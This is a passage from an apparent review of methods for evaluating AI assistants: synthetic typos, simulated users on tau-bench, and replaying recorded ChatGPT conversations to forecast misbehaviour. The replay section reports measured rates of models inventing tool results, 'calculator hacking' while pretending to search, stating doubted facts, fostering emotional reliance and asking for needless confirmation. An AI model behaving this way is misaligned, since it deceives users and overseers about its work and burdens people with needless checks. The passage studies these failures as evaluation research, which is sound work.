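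More natural errors also tended to reduce performance less. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on several tasks with errors from MulTypo, the naive program and a collection of real Wikipedia edits. The table shows the model's scores on school mathematics problems, averaged over four languages.

| Typos per 100 words | Naive program | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
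| 10 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At the highest rate, the choice of generator changed the score by almost 27 points, although every version had the same number of typos. Across all five tasks and three rates, MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained many human typos. If so, a naive generator will exaggerate the harm that typing errors do to current models, because it makes errors that were rare in that data.

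MulTypo may also be mild partly because it leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written as digits or words. It does so because a typo in "three" or "15" could change the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic. Users do mistype numbers, and a wrong digit in a date or booking code can be the most serious mistake in a message. To keep the labels correct, an evaluator must either leave such mistakes out or work out a new answer for each one. The Wikipedia edits have the opposite fault of including changes that are not typing errors, since some replace a word with another of different meaning.

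Perturbed inputs that look natural may not cause the same failures as real messages. Zhao et al. tested 18 fairly recent models, but not on messages that users had typed. Liu et al. and Ravichander et al. used human input, but on models far smaller than current assistants. MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards. On a phone, autocorrect removes many typos and turns others into correctly spelled words the user did not mean, which are harder for a model to recognise as mistakes.

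### Whether robustness carries over

If training on synthetic errors makes a model better at handling real ones, the two must have something in common. Early studies of machine translation disagreed on whether it does. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) compared the effects of scrambled letters and artificial keyboard errors with those of human misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. They scored the translations with BLEU, which rates out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

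Belinkov and Bisk's French-to-English system scored 42.5 BLEU on clean text and 17.4 on text full of human misspellings. Training on a synthetic mixture of scrambled words and keyboard errors raised the score on misspelled text only to 18.7, whereas training on human misspellings raised it to 36.0. Of about 40 German misspellings they examined, roughly a third came from how words sound and another third from missing letters, and their programs for generating errors produced neither kind.

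Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added random deletions and insertions to the training errors. A German-to-English system trained on clean text scored 12.5 when they inserted as many human misspellings as they could into its input. Training on the synthetic errors raised the score to 23.3, recovering half of the loss. Without deletions, the score was only 15.0, so deletions accounted for most of the gain. These systems were much more fragile than current ones, and the tests were extreme, with nearly 40% of the German words misspelled. When only 2.4% of the words were misspelled, the training improved the score by just 0.2 points.

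Both studies called their test errors natural because people had made them, but a program had inserted them into clean text. Ravichander and colleagues count such errors as synthetic, since they no longer appear where the writer made them. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their system on unaltered Reddit posts. Training on random typos had no clear effect there, lowering the score by 0.5 points for translation from English to French and raising it by 0.5 in the other direction. The posts differed from ordinary text in their slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", and training on random typos helps little with these. The posts did not contain especially many spelling errors.

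The later studies found more benefit, but it varied widely. In NoiseQA, adding synthetic errors to BERT's training data recovered 8.8 of the 17.5 points lost with human speech, but only 0.6 of the 2.8 points lost with human typing. Synthetic speech errors were the best preparation for human typing errors, better even than synthetic typing errors. Náplava and colleagues' finding that the mix of error types hardly matters therefore applies to how much errors harm a model trained on clean text, not to which synthetic errors will prepare a model for real ones.

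Researchers in image classification have argued over the same question. ImageNet-C, a standard perturbation test in that field, applies fifteen corruptions to photographs, including noise, blur and simulated weather. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) explains that such tests are common because natural ones are costly to build, which is also why Liu and colleagues altered dialogues. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues studied 204 models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to changes that arise naturally between datasets. The main exception to the general lack of progress was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but fell far short of closing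 the gap. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), by Hendrycks and colleagues, disputes the pessimistic conclusion.

Robustness to perturbed inputs often fails to carry over to real ones, but the text studies suggest when it might. LAUG and NoiseQA put synthetic speech through a real recogniser, and training on the transcripts helped with human speech. Training on random typos did not help with Reddit posts, which were unusual in other ways. Many natural changes in images resemble the Reddit case. ImageNet-V2, for example, is a newer test set that differs from the original ImageNet because of biases in how its makers selected the photographs, so a model that has learned to cope with blur has no obvious advantage on it. An evaluator who wants to use a perturbation test therefore needs real messages to get some idea of how the assistant's users differ from the test set.

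### Correcting real messages instead of damaging clean ones

An evaluator with some real messages can also correct the mistakes in them, instead of adding mistakes to clean text. Náplava and colleagues took 2,223 Czech sentences from users of the website reverso.net, had people correct them, and ran a translation system on both versions. The system scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, so the users' mistakes lowered its score by 7.6 points. Training on KaziText's errors raised the score on the originals to 47.0, recovering about half of the loss, and lowered the score on the corrected sentences by only 0.4. Running the originals through an automatic corrector first raised their score only to 44.1.

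Náplava and colleagues compared performance on Czech sentences as users wrote them with performance on corrected versions. As in a perturbation test, the two versions are of the same sentence, so differences in subject or difficulty can't explain the result. But the users, not the evaluator, determine where the errors fall, how often they occur and how they combine. A company could do the same with a few hundred messages from its logs. It could then perturb the corrected versions and check whether its generator lowered performance as much as the users' errors did, a comparison that Náplava and colleagues did not report.

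The method measures only the harm done by mistakes that a corrector can remove. Slang and unusual phrasing may survive correction, and a request that lacks the day of travel will still lack it after correction. Correctors also have to guess what the user meant. If a caller's transcript contains only "free people", a corrector who hasn't heard the recording might not realise that the caller wanted tickets for three.

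## Simulated users and what they miss

An edited message stays the same whatever the assistant does, but much of what goes wrong in conversations with assistants develops over several turns. A caller might hold back a detail until the assistant asks for it, misunderstand a question and answer a different one, or give up after the assistant suggests the wrong train for the third time. This behavior depends on what the assistant has just said, so no program can write the caller's lines beforehand.

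A *user simulator* writes them as the conversation goes along. It is usually a language model with a private brief that says who the user is and what they want. If g is the brief, u the user's messages and a the assistant's replies, the simulator draws each new message from a distribution

P(uₜ | g, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Unlike a perturbation, which changes one user turn without taking the system's replies into account, a simulated user can react to those replies. It could therefore withhold information, misunderstand or give up, but it may do so much less often than people do.

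### One task from τ-bench

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, which has 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) includes the brief for one of the shop tasks. The simulator plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange two items for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no keyboard that is clicky, full-size and backlit, he would rather exchange only the thermostat.

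The agent never sees this brief. It has the shop's policies and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. It has to identify the customer, look up the order, search for replacements and find out the customer's condition for the keyboard. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, an agent fails if it sends Rossi a silent one or exchanges nothing. In other tasks the customer also wants information, such as the refund for switching to a cheaper lamp, and the program searches the agent's messages for the right figure.

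As in EVA-Bench, the correct database is the same however the conversation goes, so nobody has to grade the dialogue. But the result still depends on the simulator. If the simulated Rossi doesn't mention his condition, the agent may fail through no fault of its own, and if he gives every detail in his first message, the agent has less to do than with most customers.

### The same tasks with people

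In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, in place of a simulator. Three people did each task, which made 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the briefs and the database check stayed the same. The researchers then ran 31 language models as simulators on the same tasks.

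The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. Its failure rate was therefore 22.2% with that simulator and 36.4% with people, so an operator who trusted the simulator would expect only about six failures for every ten that occurred with people. The margin of error on the human figure is about four points, so chance can't explain the difference. The result doesn't show whether testing with simulators would identify the better of two agents, because people talked to only one.

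Four simulators trained specifically to imitate people erred in the other direction, and the agent's success rate with each was below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, which is different from behaving like a difficult customer.

Even the human figure may be too favourable. The participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which the participant had not made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. One researcher checked GPT-5's decisions on 51 conversations and considered six of the 15 it had rejected acceptable. A customer who misreads a question or abandons the task looks much like a careless participant, so the screening may have removed some of the behaviour that simulators lack.

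### How the simulated customers behaved

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote a full sentence with both details and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

Zhou and colleagues counted such habits automatically, mostly by searching for particular words and patterns. The table gives the share of user turns in which each occurred.

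| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Politeness, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also used more accusing language than simulators did. One participant called the airline's fees ridiculous and asked why the agent couldn't just waive them, while simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. The counts cover every turn, not just those that followed an agent's mistake, so they don't measure how people react to a particular error.

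To compare simulators, the study combines six measures into a User-Sim Index, or USI. Four of them cover behaviour: style of communication (D₁), how the user gives information (D₂), clarification (D₃) and reaction to errors (D₄). Each is an average of similarity scores for individual habits. If a habit has frequency M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

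For GPT-4o, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100, for politeness and about 7 for short turns.

The next measure, *calibration error*, compares the agent's success with simulators and with people. The researchers sort tasks into groups by difficulty, find the gap between the two success rates in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps:

C = Σ w_b · |S_b − H_b|.

Here S_b and H_b are the success rates in group b with simulated and human users, in per cent, and w_b is the group's share of the tasks. The last measure, E, shows how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match those that people gave in a survey. The index is then a plain average:

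USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + (100 − C) + E] / 6.

The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the older and cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

An evaluator who only wants the right failure rate should look at C, not the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the lowest of all the simulators and the same as between people, but its index was 60.3 because it wrote so unlike a customer. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. Sounding like people and causing as many failures as people do are evidently different skills, and the index averages them, so it doesn't show which one a simulator has.

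Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator behave more naturally by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. This shows that a change that makes a simulator seem more human can also make its success rate less accurate, though one prompt on 50 tasks is too little evidence to determine whether prompting can work.

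### When the customer and the database disagree

In Zhou and colleagues' study, 63.6% of the conversations passed the automatic check. The study also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants rated 70.6% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

These percentages imply that people judged about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the 63.6% from the check. But the two verdicts differed in about 230 of the 495 conversations, nearly as many as if they were unrelated. Similar failure rates can therefore come from largely different sets of failed conversations.

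Either verdict can be wrong. A participant can't see the database, so they may be satisfied with an exchange that the agent booked wrongly. The check accepts only one final state, even if another would have satisfied the customer, and later audits of τ-bench found errors in some of its tasks. The verdicts can also differ when the agent correctly refuses a request that the shop's policy forbids, because the agent passes but the customer doesn't get what they wanted. In the survey, participants could mark a task as blocked by policy, and 81% of the conversations they marked this way had passed.

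A model also could not supply the customers' opinions, so a company that defines failure as a customer who would not come back needs to ask customers. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, but much more generous about the experience. On a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, its average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs, more than half the scale's range.

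### Which people the simulator resembles

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score considerably. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake a difference of up to about nine points for progress. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks in its training data, and the effect of that would be hard to separate from greater skill at playing customers.

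They then compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four of 18 tasks. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants reported their own dialect. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer.

| Customers | Agent's success | Calibration error |
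|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated rate is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. For speakers of Standard American English it was almost exactly right on average, but the calibration error shows that it was too high on some tasks and too low on others. For speakers of African American Vernacular English it was more than ten points too high. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Race and dialect went together in the recruitment, so the study can't show that wording caused the gap. Even so, the results show that a simulator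 can be about right on average for one group of customers and badly wrong for another, and that the overall average would hide this.

Among adults under 35, the agent's success rate was 46.2% with Indian participants, 43.5% with Kenyans and 43.7% with Nigerians. These differences could be due to chance.

The study also bears on coverage, because the researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people and judged who was at fault in each.

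| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who had only the simulated failures would work mostly on the agent's execution. The failures with human users suggest that the agent should also check what customers mean and notice when they have left something out. However, some of the users' mistakes probably come from the role-play. A participant who misreads the brief may ask for the wrong lamp, and an actual owner would be less likely to make that mistake.

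### How much of the error is selection

Seshadri and colleagues report that tests with simulated customers underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. This is surprising because simulators are supposed to make tasks easy, but it may partly result from how the researchers measured difficulty.

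They ran each task five times with the simulator and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. They then picked three tasks with no successes, three with one, and so on up to five. But five runs give only a rough idea of a task's difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, the probability that it fails all five times is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A third of such tasks would therefore fall in the 0% group, and a new set of simulated runs would include some successes on them. Likewise, some tasks with five successes out of five are only fairly easy.

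The size of the selection effect depends on how the true rates are spread, which nobody knows. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, tasks with k successes in five runs have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7. Tasks in the 0% group would succeed about 14% of the time with the simulator, and tasks in the 100% group about 86%. Selection would account for nearly half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks.

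Under the same assumption, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still have a calibration error of about nine points. The error for speakers of Standard American English, 11.7 points, is not far above that. Selection can't explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because both did tasks from the same set. It also doesn't explain much of the error on moderately hard tasks. Tasks with three successes out of five would have a true success rate of about 57%, but the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants.

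The groups seem unstable. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times, 11 tasks moved to a different group. They took this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But even if every recorded rate had been exactly right, chance alone would have moved seven or eight tasks, and more if the tasks at 0% and 100% were not truly impossible or certain. To separate the effect of the prompt from chance, the researchers would have had to repeat the runs with the original prompt. Using those new runs for the comparison with people would also have removed the selection effect.

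Zhou and colleagues' study is much less exposed to this problem because they based each task's difficulty on the average over all their simulators.

### Simulators that break their own rules

A simulator can also fail to follow its brief. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators for this on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of requirements for each task, such as not inventing facts and not giving information before the agent asks for it. A conversation counted as faithful only if the simulator met every requirement that applied.

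The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and in 24.4% of the successful conversations the simulator had broken a rule. In one phone-support task, the simulator opened with a name and phone number that the agent hadn't asked for. In another, it claimed to have turned off airplane mode but never did.

The most common violation, giving information too early, barely affected success. The agent's success rate averaged about four points lower in conversations where it happened, but the direction varied across simulators and subject areas. This casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' explanation for their inflated success rates, which is that simulators make the agent's job easy by volunteering information, cooperating after errors and never showing real annoyance. They did not test which of these behaviors matters. If GPT-5.2 resembles GPT-5.5 in this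 respect, early disclosure may matter less than the other two.

Early disclosure by simulated users still hides failures. In successful conversations where the simulator gave too much away, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. An agent that never asks for a phone number can pass a test in which every customer offers one. The final success rate would not show this problem, so a developer has to read the conversations or count the agent's questions.

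The study involved no human users, and a simulator can follow its brief without being realistic. Real customers often volunteer their phone number, so a simulator that always waits to be asked may follow its brief but isn't typical. Claude's grading was also imperfect. In the phone-support tasks, a program independently checked whether the simulator had taken the required actions. It found 54 conversations with a missing action, and in 23 of them Claude had passed the simulator on every requirement.

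Jain and Sandhu show that simulation is cheap. Gemma-31B, an openly available model, was faithful in 84.5% of conversations, at a cost of 1.75 cents each. A thousand simulated customers would cost less than $20, not counting the agent's running costs.

### Models trained on real users' messages

Most simulators are assistant models told to act as users, and their training has made them clear, patient and helpful. UserLM, by contrast, is a language model trained on WildChat to write the user's side of a conversation.

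Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared it with six prompted simulators, each made by giving GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 or Gemma 3 a general or a detailed character to play. They took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, on subjects from cybersecurity to song-writing, and summarised what each user wanted. Every simulator then pursued the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

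Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. UserLM wrote 90, and the prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The prompted simulators also praised the assistant far more than real users did and revealed more about their supposed lives. The researchers measured how far each simulator's mix of reactions, such as praise, complaints and requests to try again, was from that of real users, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common). UserLM scored 6.7, and the others scored between 25.4 and 45.4.

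UserLM had two advantages. It was trained on WildChat, the source of part of the test set, and the researchers followed its makers' advice to reject any message shorter than 3 or longer than 25 words. It also failed to reproduce habits specific to some subjects. For example, real users who wanted help with job applications mentioned former clients and colleagues, but UserLM generally didn't.

UserLM did poorly on τ-bench, where Zhou and colleagues gave it an index of 62.0, below many ordinary assistants. It used an average of 4.8 names, numbers and codes per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Imitating someone who wants a poem takes little more than writing a plausible next message. Playing the customer Yusuf Rossi is harder for a small model because it has to keep track of an order number and a condition about keyboards over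 many turns.

The comparison by Liu, Yun and colleagues bears only indirectly on coverage. It shows which kinds of user behaviour a simulator leaves out, and a simulator that never complains can't show how an assistant handles complaints. But nobody graded the assistant's answers, so we don't know which failures are missed as a result.

It is hard to judge reliably whether a simulated message sounds human. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge simulated users against real ones from four collections of conversations. Simulators rated as realistic could still use a noticeably different range of vocabulary from people, and closely matched simulators sometimes swapped ranks when a different model judged them.

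### Choosing between two assistants

Developers often only want to know which of two assistants is better, and simulators have a more encouraging record on this question. SimulatorArena (2025) tested whether simulated users could replace people in ranking assistants. Hathidara and colleagues report that its rankings correlated strongly with human rankings on two kinds of task, math tutoring and document writing. According to Zhou and colleagues, the study covered 18 assistants and 909 conversations, and simulators given a profile of the user agreed more closely with human ratings.

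This is direct evidence on ranking, which the τ-bench studies lack. In both tasks, though, the person is mostly trying to get something done together with the assistant. Even with a strong correlation over 18 assistants, the ranking can also be wrong among close competitors, which are usually the ones a developer is choosing between.

An evaluator needs to know whether simulated users react when an assistant gets worse. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes an experiment at Google with more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes. Paid participants were randomly assigned to either a helpful shopping assistant or one that misread keywords and searched badly on purpose. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

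The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only instructions, one also received examples of similar human conversations at each turn, and one had further training on the human conversations. To test whether the two data-based simulators could adapt, the researchers let them learn only from conversations with the good assistant and then paired them with the bad one. Both became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. The simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient.

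A prompted simulator could therefore miss a decline in service that would annoy real customers, while one trained on real conversations is more likely to detect it. However, the bad assistant was deliberately made bad, and most software updates change far less. A separate program could also recognise nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, even those from the best simulator. As on τ-bench, how human a simulator sounded was separate from how usefully it reacted.

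Comparing two assistants with simulated users has another weakness, which *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls user drift. A brief such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves almost everything about the person open, and the language model playing the user fills in the rest from the conversation. If one health coach uses technical language about training, the model may begin to write as a serious athlete, while a coach who talks about exercise in general terms may turn the same brief into someone who rarely exercises. The two coaches are then compared on different clients, although the test was meant to give them the same one.

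In a randomised trial with people, the assignment can't change who the participants already are. Let Y be the user's rating, A the assistant and x the kind of person. The average rating that a simulation gives for assistant a is

E[Y | A = a] = Σ E[Y | A = a, x] · P(x | A = a), summed over x.

Randomly assigning real people to two assistants makes the distribution of user types, P(x | A = a), the same for both, but a simulator may play a different mix of users with each assistant. Suppose easy-going users rate every assistant 4 and demanding users rate every assistant 3. If the simulator plays an easy-going user in half of its conversations with the first assistant and 70% of those with the second, the assistants' average ratings are 3.5 and 3.7, although they are equally good.

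To detect drift, Lin, Yun and colleagues had simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. They asked the simulated users about things the conversation shouldn't change, including race, citizenship and political party. For most models, the answers differed between the two versions of the assistant, though by widely varying amounts. A small difference would appear by chance, so the measure overstates drift somewhat. But when the researchers added more fixed details to the briefs, the answers often became more alike, and the measured effect of the assistant changed before settling.

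A longer brief doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the choice of details matters. In a related test with opinion surveys, adding general facts such as region, income and education made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion and questions tied to the survey's subject then reduced it. Tasks like Rossi's are probably less vulnerable, because the brief fixes the order, the items and the condition, and a program checks the result. Drift could still make him more patient with one agent than with another when they correct mistakes.

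## Replaying recorded conversations through a new model

In *replay*, an evaluator takes the opening of a recorded conversation and has a new model write the next answer in place of the old assistant's. The user's messages are real, including their typing errors, missing details and changes of mind, but the user can't react to the new answer. Simulated users can react, but they often behave unlike people.

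OpenAI calls its version of this method *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. Few evaluators have checked results from perturbation tests or simulated users against the same assistant's real traffic in this way.

### From old conversations to a forecast

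The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in a copy of the production system.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
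5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Call the old model Y and the new one X, and let D_Y(h) be the frequency of opening h among Y's users. The forecast for failure c is

r_c(X→Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · f_c(X, h), summed over all openings h,

where f_c(X, h) is the probability that X's next answer to h shows the failure. The real rate after release has the same form, with D_X in place of D_Y. A perturbation test makes up its own mix of inputs, while replay borrows the mix from the previous model's users. If the copy of the production system is accurate, the forecast goes wrong only to the extent that the openings have changed.

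Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample leaves out business customers, programmers and anyone who attached a file, so the forecasts don't cover them. GPT-5 graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

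None of the 20 is a misunderstanding like booking a trip to Liverpool for a passenger who wants to go to Cambridge, so the study is only indirect evidence about robustness. But the same method would work for a booking assistant if the grader were instructed to flag any answer that acts on a detail the user had withdrawn. Such failures are much more common than hateful content, so a far smaller sample would be enough.

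The rates are per answer. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented its tools' results in about 0.2% of answers. If every answer carried the same independent risk, about 2% of ten-answer conversations would contain at least one such failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate than forecasts that are simpler to make, and Williams and colleagues compared it with two of these. The first takes each failure's rate in the previous model as the forecast for the new one. The second uses the new model's results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 failures, and OpenAI uses its models' results on them in launch decisions.

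Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the real rates of those nine failures changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content. None of the models had given unsafe answers to the prompts on that topic, so the prompts could not predict a change. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven. If small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

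A replay forecast can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when the copy of the production system is poor. For hateful content, the replayed rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from about 18 to 39. Because both replayed rates were too low, comparing them still showed an increase.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

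Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will correlate highly with the actual rates. GPT-5.2's old rates also do this. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that the old rates would not change. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

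The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Real rate | Replay's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning doubts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Hateful content | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
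| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It was much less accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

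Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). The scoring rule measures how improbable each forecast makes the number of failures that occurred. If the real rate is r and the forecast is p, the penalty for the error is approximately

r · ln(r/p) − r + p.

An error of a given factor therefore counts more when the failure is common. Replay's 2.5-fold error on doubtful facts counted against it more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Replay's large gain over the simpler forecast on tool results almost exactly offset its loss on doubtful facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Because the result depended so heavily on these three failures, the test could neither show that replay was better nor rule it out.

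Williams and colleagues point out that replay predicted the new model's rates better than the previous model's rates did for 8 of the 11 failures whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 others. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for those 11 failures, and nobody knows before the release which rates will change. A developer could still reasonably use replay as a warning that a rate is about to change, and rely on the old rates for failures where replay shows little change.

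Replay also did well on its one test of coverage. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic search of replayed answers would have revealed it before release. However, they ran this check already knowing what the failure was, and calculator hacking was easy to find because it was the most common form of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, a search of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so there was none for replay to miss.

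### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis later. They registered the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the replay environment more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

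They then discovered that they had miscalculated the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts and had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made replay look better than it was. The table gives the p-values at each stage. A small value means luck alone would rarely give replay such a large advantage.

| Version | Replay against previous rates | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
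|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first version existed when OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model, and it showed no clear advantage over either alternative. Williams and colleagues caution that the 0.047 does not confirm their hypothesis, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the results. The registration still lets readers see how much the final figures depended on a better replay environment and one miscopied number.

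### Changed usage and an imperfect copy

A replay forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the replay environment differs from the real system. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. With r(X) as the real rate for model X, the error splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

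The first factor on the right measures how usage has changed by comparing old openings with new ones in the same environment. The second measures the environment's faults by comparing replay with real deployment for the same model and users. The two can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast may contain two errors.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Changed usage alone would have put forecasts off by at most about 2.5 times, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the production system's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably better, but testing this will require another release.

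A developer can look for environment errors before a release by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model, whose real rates are already known. This would reveal a general fault in the copied environment, but it might miss a fault that affects only the new model, for example if the new model relies on a tool that the old one rarely used.

### Imitating the tools

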